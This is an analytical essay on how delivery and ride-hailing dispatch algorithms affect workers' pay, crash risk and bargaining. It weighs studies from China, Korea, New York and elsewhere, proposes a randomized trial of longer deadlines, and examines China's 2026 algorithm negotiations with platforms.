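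Under the fixed rates, companies no longer gain automatically by making drivers look busier, but they also don't gain by keeping them busy. At a real utilization rate of 53.3%, a 30-minute trip takes up about 56 minutes of a driver's working time, so the $29.07 trip payment comes to about $31 an hour before expenses. If the companies recruited so many drivers that the real rate fell to 45%, the same trip would take up 67 minutes, and drivers would make about $26 an hour. The commission can lower the fixed rate to compensate, but only after a public process. Companies that expect a review would again have a reason to make drivers look busy, though the new rules on notice and access make that harder.

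### Working for the account in China

Chinese drivers call the work of keeping their account in good standing with the dispatch system *yang hao*. They accept trips that barely pay, stay online through the rush hours and try hard to get good reviews, because they believe a low score will bring them fewer and worse orders. For *A Political Economy Analysis of Platform Labor Control* (2026), Liu Yong, Zhang Ruiqi and Zhou Shaodong interviewed 157 ride-hailing drivers and 91 taxi drivers about this in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu in October and November 2025.

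One driver said that drivers can lose 12 service points over a passenger's complaint and need 500 trips to win them back. In Zibo, where officials put the average at about ten orders per car per day, that would be 50 days' work. Drivers also described accepting discounted rides they would rather refuse. If a driver who normally makes 6,000 yuan a month gets 1% fewer orders for a month after refusing a ride, the refusal costs him 60 yuan. He is better off accepting any trip that loses him less than that. The platform can fill unattractive trips this way without raising the pay for them.

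Most of the drivers interviewed worked 10 to 14 hours a day, and many were afraid to take weekends off. The score is tied to the account, so a driver who moves to another platform has to build a new one. Taxi drivers have also begun to worry about scores, because many now get 50 to 80% of their trips through apps and can lose points for refusing one. They could drive past someone waving on the street without a penalty.

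The study is better evidence of what drivers believe than of how the software works. The platforms don't publish their scoring rules, and the researchers had no dispatch records to check the drivers' accounts against. They found some of the drivers through other drivers, who may have shared the same theories. In the Uber audit, drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. This could mean that accepting trips leads to better offers, or that drivers with better offers have less reason to refuse.

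Drivers have reason to fear losing orders even if their theories about the score are wrong. China had 7.48 million licensed ride-hailing drivers in 2024 and about 31 million trips a day in December 2025, or roughly four trips a day per licence, though many licence holders don't drive every day. A city survey in Haikou found that full-time drivers were online for about 13 hours a day and took in 200 to 280 yuan a day after the platform's commission, or 15 to 22 yuan an hour. Some provinces have lowered the cap on that commission to 27%, but that doesn't reduce the time drivers spend waiting. When thousands of drivers stay online longer to protect their scores, more cars are available and each driver waits longer for the next trip.

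## Whether dispatch systems cause crashes and injuries

Riders have many reasons to hurry, and people who hurry in traffic are more likely to crash. But delivery apps also put far more riders on the road, so crashes would rise even if every deadline were generous. Very few studies separate these two effects, which is necessary to attribute crashes to the software.

### What crash counts leave out

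Shanghai's traffic police counted one death or injury involving delivery workers every 2.5 days in the first half of 2017, or about 72 in total. In the first half of 2019, they counted 5 deaths and 324 injuries, according to Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*. That is more than four times as many, but the two figures may not cover the same workers, because the 2019 total includes parcel couriers, according to *Joint Infrastructure Planning and Order Assignment for On-Demand Food-Delivery Services* (2025). Riders for the meal-delivery platforms Ele.me and Meituan were involved in 111 and 109 of that year's 325 accidents, respectively. If the 2017 figure covered only meal-delivery workers, the increase was closer to threefold.

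The rise in New South Wales looks more dramatic. The Week reports 2 serious injuries to food-delivery riders in 2017 and 75 in 2020. What this means for a rider's risk depends on how much riding they did, as these invented hours show:

| | Serious injuries | Hours ridden | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 200,000 | 10 |
| 2020, if delivery grew 15-fold | 75 | 3 million | 25 |
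| 2020, if delivery grew 75-fold | 75 | 15 million | 5 |

The same 75 injuries could mean that riding became two and a half times as dangerous or half as dangerous. The starting figure is also uncertain, because a year with two injuries could easily come from a true average of about 0.25 to 7 a year. The underlying increase might therefore be tenfold rather than 37-fold.

Deaths are easier to count than injuries but even rarer. At least ten delivery workers died on New York's streets in 2024, up from seven in 2023, according to Documented's *Delivery Worker Union Leader Injured on the Job* (2026). Even if the risk stayed constant at an average of seven deaths a year, ten or more workers would die in about one year in six.

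Many delivery injuries are never recorded as delivery injuries. In the Australian state of Victoria, one in 20 people who went to hospital after an e-bike accident said they were working at the time. A patient who doesn't mention the job, perhaps because of a visa or an insurance policy that excludes paid work, is recorded like any other cyclist. Better recording can therefore make an industry appear more dangerous.

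It also matters whether injuries are measured per order or per courier. By 2022, Meituan's full-time couriers rode fewer kilometres per order than in 2019 but probably more per day. If the risk per kilometre stayed the same, the company could truthfully report that its deliveries had become safer even though these couriers were probably more likely to get hurt on a given day.

Governments don't always measure exposure either. When a Singaporean legislator asked whether the transport ministry had assessed drivers' and delivery riders' accident risk by distance travelled, the ministry said it does not rely purely on such measures and assesses risk "holistically" (Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Accident Risk for Taxi and Private Hire Car Drivers* (2026)).

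### Surveys of riders

Surveys can reach people who never reported a crash. *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes* (Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 39% of food-delivery riders in Milan had at least one road accident in the past year, and that estimates from elsewhere put the share who have had a crash at between 25% and 35%. In a New York City survey of 1,650 delivery workers, 21.9% had been injured on the job and 20.8% had been assaulted.

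In September 2026 the City University of New York's public health school published a survey of the city's delivery riders. CUNY SPH's *NYC delivery workers injured at more than five times the national rate* (2026) reports a far higher injury rate among them than among workers in general. The riders blamed the apps' control over the pace and conditions of their work.

A ratio like this depends on how injuries are counted in each group. Official American workplace injury figures come mostly from employers' records, leave out minor cases that need only first aid, and adjust for hours worked. Suppose 20 of 100 riders report an injury in a year, against 4 of 100 workers in the official records. The ratio is five. If half the riders' injuries were scrapes that an employer wouldn't have recorded, it falls to 2.5. If the riders also work half as many hours as the comparison group, it rises back to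 five.

How a survey recruits riders can also change its result. If 20% of riders have been injured and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about injuries, 33% of respondents will report an injury. This bias is a concern for *Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents*, a Brazilian web survey shared through social media and in person. Of its 563 respondents, 44.1% had had a work accident in the past year, and 82.8% of the accidents happened in traffic.

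In that survey, the share among people who worked more than ten hours a day was 49.1%, not much higher than the average. If risk simply grew with time on the road, the difference should have been larger. But people who work long hours may be more experienced, or those who got hurt may have cut their hours before answering. The survey also counts someone with three accidents the same as someone with one, which hides part of any effect of long hours.

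*Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers*, a systematic review, found that such surveys are hard to combine because their definitions and recall periods differ. It adds that workers in precarious jobs are likely to underreport. Together, the surveys leave little doubt that crashes and injuries are common among delivery workers, but they can't show how many a different dispatch system would have prevented.

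### When a delivery platform comes to town

China's dominant delivery platform entered different cities at different times, so researchers can compare cities that already had it with cities that didn't yet. *Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026) does this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If accidents rose from 1,000 to 1,150 a year in cities the platform had just entered, but from 1,000 to 1,050 in similar cities without it, the method would attribute the extra 100 accidents to the platform's arrival.

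The comparison would mislead if the platform went first to fast-growing cities, where traffic was getting worse anyway. The researchers therefore match cities that were about equally likely to get the platform. They also use instrumental variables, a technique based on something that influenced the platform's arrival but has no other connection to accidents. They conclude that the platform's entry significantly increased traffic accidents.

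They explain the increase with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to judge outcomes against a reference point and take more risks when they are below it. A rider who is running late may already count the fine as a loss, and so prefer a dangerous shortcut that might avoid it to riding safely and certainly being fined.

This is plausible, but the platform brings more than its deadlines. It also brings riders. If new riders spend 4 million hours a year on the road and have 25 accidents per million hours, like ordinary e-bike commuters in this example, they add 100 accidents a year. That would account for the whole increase in the example without any pressure from the software. (Arrival could also remove some accidents, because a person who orders dinner doesn't drive to a restaurant. The method measures the net effect.)

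The best evidence for time pressure is that accidents increased more in places where the platform's algorithm caused more friction, customers were more impatient and riders were in a more vulnerable position. The prospect-theory explanation predicts this pattern. But impatient customers may also order more often, and a city with many people in need of work may have more riders. Comparing accidents per delivery hour across cities would help distinguish these explanations.

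The study is therefore good evidence of a delivery externality, since the platform's arrival made roads more dangerous. To find out whether longer deadlines would undo the harm, a regulator needs a study in which riders are already working and only the dispatch software changes.

### Fewer accidents with automatic dispatch

Many South Korean delivery apps show each new order to several riders at once and give it to the first one to accept, which riders have to do while watching traffic. Baedal Minjok, the country's largest food-delivery platform, has an optional AI dispatch system that offers each order to one rider at a time, based on the rider's location and current deliveries. The rider can refuse the order, but no one else can take it while they decide.

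*Trust under Pressure* (Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) used the platform's data to compare how accident rates changed among riders who adopted AI dispatch and riders who didn't. Adoption reduced accident rates by 60%, and the effect was stronger for less experienced riders. The proposed reason is that choosing their own orders distracts riders, because they have to compare distances, fees and addresses quickly, often while moving. Less experienced riders would gain most from automatic offers if they find these comparisons harder.

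Riders chose whether to opt in, which makes the result harder to interpret. Difference-in-differences accounts for permanent differences between the groups, such as a cautious temperament, but not for changes that happened at the same time as adoption. A rider who switched to AI dispatch because he had decided to work more calmly might have had fewer accidents anyway.

An earlier analysis by the same project found a smaller effect. It compared riders who used AI dispatch with riders who didn't over the same period, and users were 27.8% less likely to have an accident, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin's 'AI Recommended Dispatch' Reduces Rider Accident Probability by 27.8%*. Kyung wrote in an Asia Business Daily column, *AI Automatic Dispatch Reduces Accidents*, that the figure stayed at about 27% after the researchers accounted for gender, age, past deliveries and weather.

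Both figures could be right. If adoption cuts a rider's accident rate by 60% and adopters still end up only 27.8% below everyone else, they must have started out higher:

0.40 × adopters' earlier rate = 0.722 × non-adopters' rate

adopters' earlier rate ≈ 1.8 × non-adopters' rate

If the two analyses used the same period and sample, riders who opted in had 80% more accidents before opting in than those who didn't opt in. This could happen if newcomers were both more accident-prone and more likely to want the software's help. But the analyses may have used different periods or samples.

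Other figures for the same system are less useful. Asia Business Daily reported a conference version in which risk fell "by 130%", which is impossible. One explanation is that accidents were 130% more common without AI dispatch, which would make the reduction 57%. The newspaper also cited an internal company report that accident rates fell by 47% and delivery times by 15% between January 2019 and January 2020. The company introduced the system in 2020, so most of that improvement probably came from something else.

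Karamshetty and colleagues also found that riders who had an accident while using AI dispatch became less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it. If accident-prone riders stop using the system after they crash, the remaining users will look safer each month even if the software has no effect on safety. Analysts can avoid this bias by continuing to count riders as adopters after they stop using it.

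Some riders had worried that AI dispatch would distract them more, because they would have to accept or reject its offers on the road. Others complained that it didn't always suggest the best route. The accident data are good evidence against the first concern but don't address the second. The company also had an interest in the outcome, since it supplied the data and publicized the earlier result while promoting the system.

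None of this tests the effect of deadlines, because AI dispatch changes how a rider gets an order, and the study attributes the fall in accidents to attention rather than time. The finding is most relevant to apps where riders still race for offers, as the riders interviewed in Sydney did. It is less relevant to riders like the specialized ones in Beijing, who couldn't choose their orders anyway.

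### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing increases or reduces road deaths. In *The Cost of Convenience* (2020), John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived and found about 3% more deaths and fatal accidents afterward. They attribute the increase to more driving, as vehicle mileage, congestion and new car registrations also rose.

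Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis came to the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2021). They argued that the date Uber entered a city is a poor measure of how much people used it, since usage varied enormously between and within cities. They found no consistent effect using entry dates, but when they used Uber's monthly trip counts for each neighbourhood, they estimated that ride-hailing had reduced American traffic deaths by 4% and alcohol-related ones by 6.1%. The reductions were concentrated at night and on weekends, when people are most likely to take a ride home from a bar.

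Ride-hailing can increase traffic and reduce drunk driving at the same time. In a hypothetical city with 100 road deaths a year, 30 involve drunk drivers. If ride-hailing prevents three of those 30 deaths but the extra traffic causes three others, the total stays the same. Deaths might fall in a city with more drinking and fewer night buses, and rise in one where most passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

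Anderson and Davis measure ride-hailing use by trip numbers, which is better than relying on the date the service arrived. But trip numbers aren't random either, because ride-hailing grows fastest in neighbourhoods that are changing in other ways. The data also came from the company under study. I expect the net effect to differ between cities.

Dispatch rules play only an indirect part here, through the surplus of waiting cars that shortens pickups but adds to traffic.

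### Why these results don't contradict one another

The number of delivery crashes is the product of three things:

crashes = orders × kilometres per order × crashes per kilometre

A platform's arrival increases the number of orders. Better routing reduces the kilometres. Less phone use and more time both reduce the crashes per kilometre. The following figures are invented, apart from the 60% reduction found in Korea:

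| | Orders a year | Km per order | Crashes per million km | Crashes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform arrives | 10 million | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Riders stop competing for offers | 10 million | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Orders double | 20 million | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Deadlines get tighter | 20 million | 2 | 2.5 | 100 |

Even after the safer dispatch system comes in, the city has 40 more crashes than it would without the platform, so a platform's arrival can raise accidents while AI dispatch reduces them. In the last row, all of the improvement is gone. A researcher who looked only at the yearly totals would see 100 crashes at both the beginning and the end, and might conclude that dispatch makes no difference.

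The last row is also the one with the least evidence behind it.

### What is known about time pressure

A study commissioned by South Korea's labour ministry found that app features such as "time-limited missions", which pay a bonus for completing a quota within a set period, may put pressure on riders and contribute to accidents, according to *Labour ministry study links delivery app algorithms to increased accident risks* (Hwang, 2026). A mission works like a deadline for a group of orders, though a rider can ignore a bonus more easily than a fine. Riders who chase bonuses also tend to work more, so more time on the road could again explain a higher number of accidents.

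Outside food delivery, *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* surveyed logistics drivers and warehouse workers. After adjustment for other differences, workers highly exposed to algorithmic management were 1.92 times as likely to report an accident as those with little or no exposure. At moderate exposure the ratio was 1.48. A real effect would likely produce a steady rise like this, but the uncertainty is wide (1.22 to 3.01 for the high-exposure group). Algorithmic management also covers far more than deadlines, and the software may direct the most dangerous jobs most closely, which could also produce this pattern.

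*Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) lists deadlines alongside piece rates, long hours and heavy exposure to traffic. A rider with tight deadlines usually faces all of these, so comparing riders with office workers or leisure cyclists can't isolate the effect of deadlines.

New York's experience also suggests that pay is only part of the problem. Since 2023 the city has required apps to pay a minimum hourly rate, now $22.13, for delivery time and some of the time between orders. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that wages have risen but that workers still rush and take risks because they fear losing access to the app. DoorDash told one worker that he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before it deactivated him. The city's report relies on workers' accounts for this, so it can't show whether injuries fell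 after the pay rule took effect.

Kavta and colleagues surveyed riders in Amsterdam and Copenhagen who had little to lose by taking longer, since they were paid by the hour and got only a warning for repeated lateness. Each rider chose between a known route of 8 to 15 minutes and a safer one of 18 to 25 minutes, which had a 20 to 80% lower chance of an accident or near miss. Some choices also offered €0.50 to €1.50 for taking the safer route. Across 202 completed questionnaires, both the safety information and the money made riders more willing to take the longer route.

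So riders do care about safety when they have time to spare. But these were hypothetical choices, and a real rider can't see a percentage for each street. The study also had no group that was paid piece rates and fined for lateness. Asking such a group the same questions would be an inexpensive way to learn how much the fines change riders' answers, though it wouldn't measure actual crashes.

The model by Zhang and Tang described earlier can't fill this gap, because it assumes that a shorter promised time leads to faster and more dangerous riding. UCLA Anderson Review's *Fining drivers hasn't worked. A model suggests penalizing the delivery app companies* explains that Zhang and Tang call the platform's conduct the "root cause" of accidents on the basis of this model. Crash data would have to show how strong the assumed link is. Police reports of fewer traffic violations after platforms changed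 their rules suggest that the link exists, but fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

### A trial of longer deadlines

The cleanest test would randomly give some riders more time. A platform could divide its cities into delivery areas and add five minutes to every rider's deadline in a randomly chosen half of them. Everything else, including fees, fines, the dispatch software and the time shown to customers, would stay the same. After a month, the two halves would swap. Since the trial would only lengthen deadlines, it wouldn't put any rider under more pressure than they already face.

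Randomizing areas is better than randomizing single orders because a rider often carries several meals at once. Extra time for one meal also relieves the pressure on the others, which would make it harder to compare orders with and without extra time.

The platform would also have to stop the dispatch software from filling the extra minutes with more orders, which it could do by capping orders per trip. Without a cap, the software may give another order to riders in the longer-deadline areas who appear to have slack, and the trial would then test longer deadlines and heavier loads together. To measure both effects, the platform could run four groups, with and without the extra time and with and without the cap.

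Existing records can't easily replace the lottery. Chen and colleagues were told that riders in Beijing with seven or eight orders got longer deadlines for new ones. Riders carry that many at the lunch peak, when the roads are also busiest. A simple comparison could therefore show more crashes among orders with long deadlines, making extra time look dangerous. The extensions for slow restaurants pose a similar problem, because a rider gets one only when he is already behind.

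A more promising natural experiment would be a rule that treats nearly identical orders differently. If a platform added three minutes to every order over 3 km, for example, researchers could compare trips of 2.95 and 3.05 km.

Crashes are rare, so a trial of longer deadlines would have to be very large. Suppose again that one order in 100,000 ends in a crash. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, the trial would need about 1,490 crashes in the group with normal deadlines, which means about 149 million orders in each group. A platform with 60 million orders a day could finish in about 50 days by enrolling a tenth of them. If longer deadlines cut crashes by 30%, the trial would need only about 15 million orders per group and would take five days. Randomizing by area raises these numbers, since crashes in one area share the same roads and weather, but a national platform could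 still finish within a few months, while a small city's regulator could not.

In *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, Kyung describes an experiment in which unionized riders agreed to be randomly assigned to different forms of dispatch. Riders using a collaborative version earned more and reported more autonomy than those under ordinary algorithmic control. The experiment measured income and attitudes, not crashes, so a trial of longer deadlines would need many more riders. A union could help recruit them and check that they received the extra time.

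The platform already holds most of the data that such a trial needs:

- every deadline, including any extension, and the number of orders the rider was carrying
- location records every few seconds, which give speed, legal distance and riding against traffic
- logged-in hours and kilometres, so that researchers can calculate risk as well as count crashes
- insurance claims and sudden stops detected by the phone

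Researchers could also use the location records to test the prospect theory explanation. If lateness makes riders take more risks, they should speed up sharply when they fall just behind schedule and ride much more calmly when they are just ahead of it.

Crash reports are the weakest part of the trial. In a complaint to the city, a New York rider said that a car hit him and put him in hospital, and that when he told the delivery app Relay about the accident, it replied that it was sorry for the inconvenience and would deactivate him. Riders who hear such stories have good reason not to report crashes. If half of all crashes go unreported in both groups, the trial can still estimate the percentage reduction correctly, but it needs twice as many orders. An independent body could recover some of the missing crashes by linking the records to hospital admissions without passing names back to the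 platform.

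## How riders' complaints, strikes and bargaining reach the algorithm

Suppose a rider carrying three meals falls and breaks his wrist. The platform's records show a phone that has stopped moving, three late orders, perhaps two complaints and, later, a rider who has logged off. The records would look much the same if he had taken a long break and then gone home.

The crash hardly affects the averages either. If one order in 100,000 ends in a crash and takes three hours instead of 25 minutes, the average delivery time rises by about a tenth of a second. The injured rider then drops out of the data until he can work again, so the next predictions are based on people who are still riding, including those who took the same shortcut without crashing.

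Somebody therefore has to report the harm, and most injured riders don't. *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023), a study of the delivery industry by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour-rights group that closed in 2025, cites a survey in which 67% of riders said they did nothing after a work injury. Only 10% sought legal aid. Those who do complain usually reach customer service, which can't change a deadline. Chen Guojiang, a Beijing rider who organised thousands of others, wanted to talk to "the person who makes the rules" instead.

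### Appeals and blame

Riders most often complain about a single fine or bad review, and by then a customer has usually decided who was at fault. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers in China about the maps and countdowns in delivery apps. Customers tended to treat the arrival time as a promise and a motionless dot on the map as a sign of laziness. One suspected that couriers who stopped moving were stalling on purpose. Another criticised a courier who had only passed through an area with poor reception.

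The app shows customers where the courier is, but not that the kitchen is late or the lift is full. Couriers know this and adjust their work to look good on the map. One knew faster shortcuts but avoided them because he would lose signal and disappear from the customer's screen. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its status looked more likely to alarm the customer. Meng and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since the couriers ride less efficiently to produce reassuring data.

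The interviewers asked people to recall memorable deliveries, which probably brought out more conflicts than a random sample of deliveries would have. Some customers doubted the map, and some couriers ignored how their movements appeared on it. The interviews can't show why the platforms designed their apps this way.

Customers and couriers both wanted the platform to explain delays. Customers asked for a reason when the arrival time changed, and couriers wanted an automatic record of when they reached and left the restaurant. Meng and colleagues suggest a button for reporting obstacles, which the app would confirm if another courier's phone showed the same problem nearby. They point out that couriers could collude to abuse it and that a courier on an empty road would get no confirmation. The button would also do little for a courier who falls, because no other phone would show the same problem.

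Appealing takes time as well. A rider who makes 7,700 yuan a month over 26 ten-hour days earns about 30 yuan an hour, so a ten-minute appeal costs him 5 yuan. He would lose money contesting a late fine of 2.50 yuan even if he were certain to win, while a 50-yuan fine for a bad review is worth contesting if he has a better than one-in-ten chance. A platform that relied on appeals to find faults in its rules would therefore miss small, frequent errors, even though these add up. In one survey cited by China Labour Bulletin, 55% of riders were fined at least once a month. In an extreme case from 2019, a rider's pay slip showed earnings of about 5,000 yuan, but after fines he owed the company about 1,500.

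A successful appeal normally cancels one penalty without changing the rule. Appeals can have a wider effect if the platform counts them by cause and fixes the common causes. Meituan's software now adds delivery time automatically in more than 30 situations, such as a slow kitchen or an unreachable customer, according to China National Radio's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026). The broadcaster interviewed a rider in Shenyang who had complained to the platform about such delays. His complaint may have helped, but so many riders had the same problem that no single appeal can explain the change.

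### What strikes achieved in China

Managers notice a strike much sooner than a pattern in appeals, because food stops arriving. China Labour Bulletin recorded eight strikes by delivery riders in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 33 in the first half of 2019, according to The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm*. Chinese censors remove news of labour disputes, so the true numbers are probably higher.

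Aiden Chau, a researcher at the group, told The Nation that sudden pay cuts set off about 90% of these strikes. A pay cut affects every rider in a city at once, whereas crashes injure riders one at a time and leave those who could say the most about the danger at home recovering. Strikes are therefore a better signal of falling pay than of danger.

Some strikers did object to deadlines. In May 2018, Meituan riders in Chongqing stopped work after the company began fining them for refusing orders. They said many of those orders were impossible to deliver in time, and that the limit for a 3 km order had dropped from 40 minutes to 36. Their figures are close to the 38 minutes that the former station manager Jin Zhuangzhuang remembered for the same year, which supports his account.

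Platforms could often defeat a strike without changing the rule that caused it. China Labour Bulletin reports that Meituan blacklisted strikers, many of whom could no longer log in. When riders in Shanwei, Guangdong province, struck in April 2023 over lost subsidies and fees as low as 3.8 yuan an order, the company brought in riders from elsewhere. It temporarily offered them 10 yuan an order, more than two and a half times the lowest local fee, and at least 200 yuan a day. They were also offered free food and lodging, with no deductions for complaints.

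Platforms can replace strikers more easily when many people need work. Meituan took on 336,000 riders in two months in early 2020, as the pandemic closed factories. China Labour Bulletin attributes that year's drop in strikes partly to this influx, and also to slower pay cuts and Covid restrictions that kept riders apart.

Public embarrassment sometimes worked faster. In early 2021, Ele.me offered riders up to 8,200 yuan for completing seven stages of deliveries over the Spring Festival. It then raised the target for the sixth stage from 200 orders a week to 380. That is 54 a day, about twice what the median full-time rider delivered in the Beijing data from later that year. Chen Guojiang, who ran a network of chat groups through which riders found legal help, lodging and advice, posted a video accusing the company of tricking riders into staying in Beijing for the holiday. Within days Ele.me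 apologised, promised extra payments and lowered the next target.

Police detained Chen the same month for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", and he reappeared only in January 2022. His video had changed a rule within days, faster than any appeal or strike described here. But his network stopped operating after his arrest, which gave other riders good reason not to take his place.

### The Indian dispute over ten-minute delivery

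In India, unions of app workers called strikes on 25 and 31 December 2025. Their demands included an end to the ten-minute grocery delivery offered by companies such as Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy. The timing put pressure on the platforms because New Year's Eve is one of their busiest days. Platforms offered riders extra pay for working that night, and Blinkit's parent company said the strike had not affected its deliveries.

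The strikes still drew a response from the government. In January 2026 the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, asked the companies to stop promising fixed delivery times in their advertising, and Blinkit dropped its ten-minute delivery slogan.

That request concerned what the companies told customers. Blinkit's parent had argued that its speed came from having small warehouses close to customers, not from fast riding, and dropping a slogan doesn't move the warehouses. It could still help riders indirectly, because a customer who was never promised ten minutes is less likely to complain when the order takes twelve. But if the dispatch software, pay and ratings stay the same, riders have as much reason to hurry as before. A regulator that wanted to change operations would have to ask for something measurable in the platforms' records, such as the riding speed each order requires.

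### Demands for a public register

Outsiders can also investigate what the software does and publish their findings, as *Renwu* and the Oxford researchers who audited Uber did. Such work can be slow. The audit came out two years after Uber changed its pricing, and when Uber disputed the figures, the researchers couldn't inspect its software to settle the matter.

In January 2025, twelve organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, asked Deliveroo, Just Eat Takeaway and Uber to make this easier. Their open letter, Privacy International's *Time to deliver answers*, makes three demands:

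- a public register of every algorithm used to manage workers
- an explanation of each algorithmic decision, including how to challenge it
- permission for workers, their representatives and public interest groups to test the algorithms

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, sets out the group's demands in more detail, citing the major companies' "poor track records". It says the register of algorithms should explain, in plain language, what each algorithm is for, where its data come from and whether it makes the final decision. The register should also show how much each input matters, at least by rating it as high, medium or low.

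A rating like this would be only approximate for software such as Meituan's, whose weights keep changing. But it would show whether fatigue or crash risk is an input at all. A union could learn more by testing the software, for example by submitting the same imaginary order for a dry day and a wet one to see whether the rider gets extra time.

A register doesn't give anyone the power to change what it shows. Privacy International calls transparency necessary but not a cure, and sees collective bargaining as an important way to get the information and use it. Unions could see sensitive details in confidence, which would weaken the objection that openness gives away trade secrets. The UK and EU also give workers some legal rights to information about automated decisions.

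### China's algorithm negotiation

The largest attempt to bargain over dispatch software took place in China in 2026. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union organisation, led it with the government's backing.

The federation had been trying to organise platform workers since 2018, with mixed results. In *积极推进新就业形态劳动者权益协商协调机制建设*, Shanghai's union federation admits that unions at every level were unsure how to protect these workers and, without guidance, were afraid to try anything new. 赵 (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that regulators had repeatedly told platforms to improve their algorithms but mostly left them to run their own pilots. Any company that changed first risked losing out to its rivals.

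The pressure increased in 2026. In February, the labour ministry and six other departments gave official guidance on workers' rights to 16 platform and logistics companies, including Meituan and DiDi, according to the People’s Government of Hunan Province's *China Issues Labor Guidance for Platform Firms to Protect Workers' Rights* (2026). In March, the union federation, the ministry and two business associations issued trial guidelines for negotiating over algorithms. These name five core topics, listed in Zou (2026), in *Trade unions to boost gig worker protections*:

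- how orders are assigned
- pay and commission
- working hours and rest
- time estimates and route planning
- performance assessment and penalties

The federation then held 68 meetings at places such as union rest stops and courier depots. The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *18家重点平台企业全部完成协商签订协议* (2026) shows that these were consultations, in which officials gathered complaints from workers and used the most common ones to set the agenda for negotiations with each platform. By 10 November, all 18 platforms had signed agreements. The federation announced this on 26 November and said the agreements covered more than 25 million workers in food delivery, ride-hailing, road freight and parcel delivery.

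### Who represents the workers

The workers' side must have at least five delegates at each platform, according to 法治日报's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026). The platform's own union selects them, with guidance from a local or industry union. Workers can nominate themselves or be recommended by a union branch. The platform's union considers moral character, type of job, length of service, sex and region, and gives priority to people who have worked steadily for a long time.

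Experienced riders know the rules well, and a delegate who quits after a month would be of little use. But preferring long-serving, active workers leaves out many of those the system has harmed most, such as riders who left after a serious crash and newcomers, who in South Korea gained most from safer dispatch. If every platform had the minimum of five delegates, there would have been 90 in all, or one for about 280,000 workers.

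Delegates chosen this way also have little independent power. In a conventional negotiation, workers can threaten to strike if the offer is poor. Chinese riders who strike risk losing access to the app, and organisers outside the official union risk arrest, as happened to Chen Guojiang. The pressure on the platforms came mainly from the state. In August the federation was aiming for agreements at 18 platforms covering 25 million workers, and by November it had met both targets, so platforms probably didn't feel free to refuse. State pressure gives workers leverage they couldn't get on their own, but only on issues where the government wants results.

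### What the platforms conceded

Wang Hailong of the federation's rights department listed the main results at the press conference, as reported in People's Daily Online's *协商成果“含金量”体现在哪？* (2026). The table adds how easily a worker could check each result.

| Commitment | Platform | Can a worker check it? |
|---|---|---|
| No deductions from pay for late orders | Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale (food delivery) | Yes, in the pay record |
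| 30 days' notice of major rule changes that affect income | SF (parcels) | Yes |
| Answers to drivers' appeals within 72 hours | T3 (ride-hailing) | Yes |
| Local minimum hourly wage written into the agreement | DiDi and T3 | Only if the agreement says which hours count |
| Overall commission cut to about 9% | Huolala (freight) | No, this requires data on all trips |
| Published rules on dispatch, pay and scores | All platforms | Workers can read the rules but can't see whether the software follows them |

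Parcel companies have also generally begun paying delivery fees directly to couriers, and ZTO has set up a procedure to review malicious complaints. Other commitments, such as Huolala's hardship fund for drivers, are closer to charity.

The effect of the wage clause depends on whether it counts all the hours a driver is online or only those spent on trips and pickups. Suppose a driver is online for ten hours, spends six of them on trips and pickups, and earns 180 yuan. That is 30 yuan per working hour but 18 per hour online. If the local minimum is 22 yuan, he earns more than the minimum for his working hours but less than the minimum for his hours online. Wang's summary doesn't specify which measure applies, and Xinhua's report of the same press conference mentions only T3 in connection with this clause.

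Although time estimates were one of the five core topics, nothing on Wang's list gives riders longer deadlines or limits how many orders they carry at once. The federation reports progress on rest and safety, but its examples are mostly about money, notice and appeals. Workers are also most likely to raise these subjects at a meeting, since they notice fines but few know how the software set their deadlines. Meituan told China National Radio that it would next test 30-minute delivery limits and pause the countdown at red lights in more places.

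It is also unclear how much the negotiation itself changed. Meituan says service points replaced late fines for its riders in the third quarter of 2025, at least five months before the guidelines came out. Taobao Flash Sale had planned to finish the same change in the cities it runs directly by the end of 2025. The best-known concession of 2026 therefore seems largely to confirm an existing policy at both companies. Earlier talks may still have contributed, because Meituan announced its plan in August 2025 at an event about negotiating algorithms with riders. A signed agreement may also make it harder to bring the fines back.

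### The case for the agreements and the doubts

In Yicai's *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* (2026), Yan Tian, a law professor at Peking University, argues for the agreements. He says platform workers are hard to organise company by company because they are numerous, scattered and quick to change jobs. Industry-wide unions can represent more of them and bargain from a stronger position. He also likes the informal meetings, which ordinary workers and academics can join. He thinks the most important feature of the talks is that they deal with the algorithm itself and require platforms to explain it.

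The 2026 procedure only partly fits Yan's argument for industry-wide unions, because each platform's own union picks the delegates. Negotiating with the whole industry still eases the prisoner's dilemma that Wang and Sun described. Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale both committed to dropping late fines, so each has less reason to bring them back.

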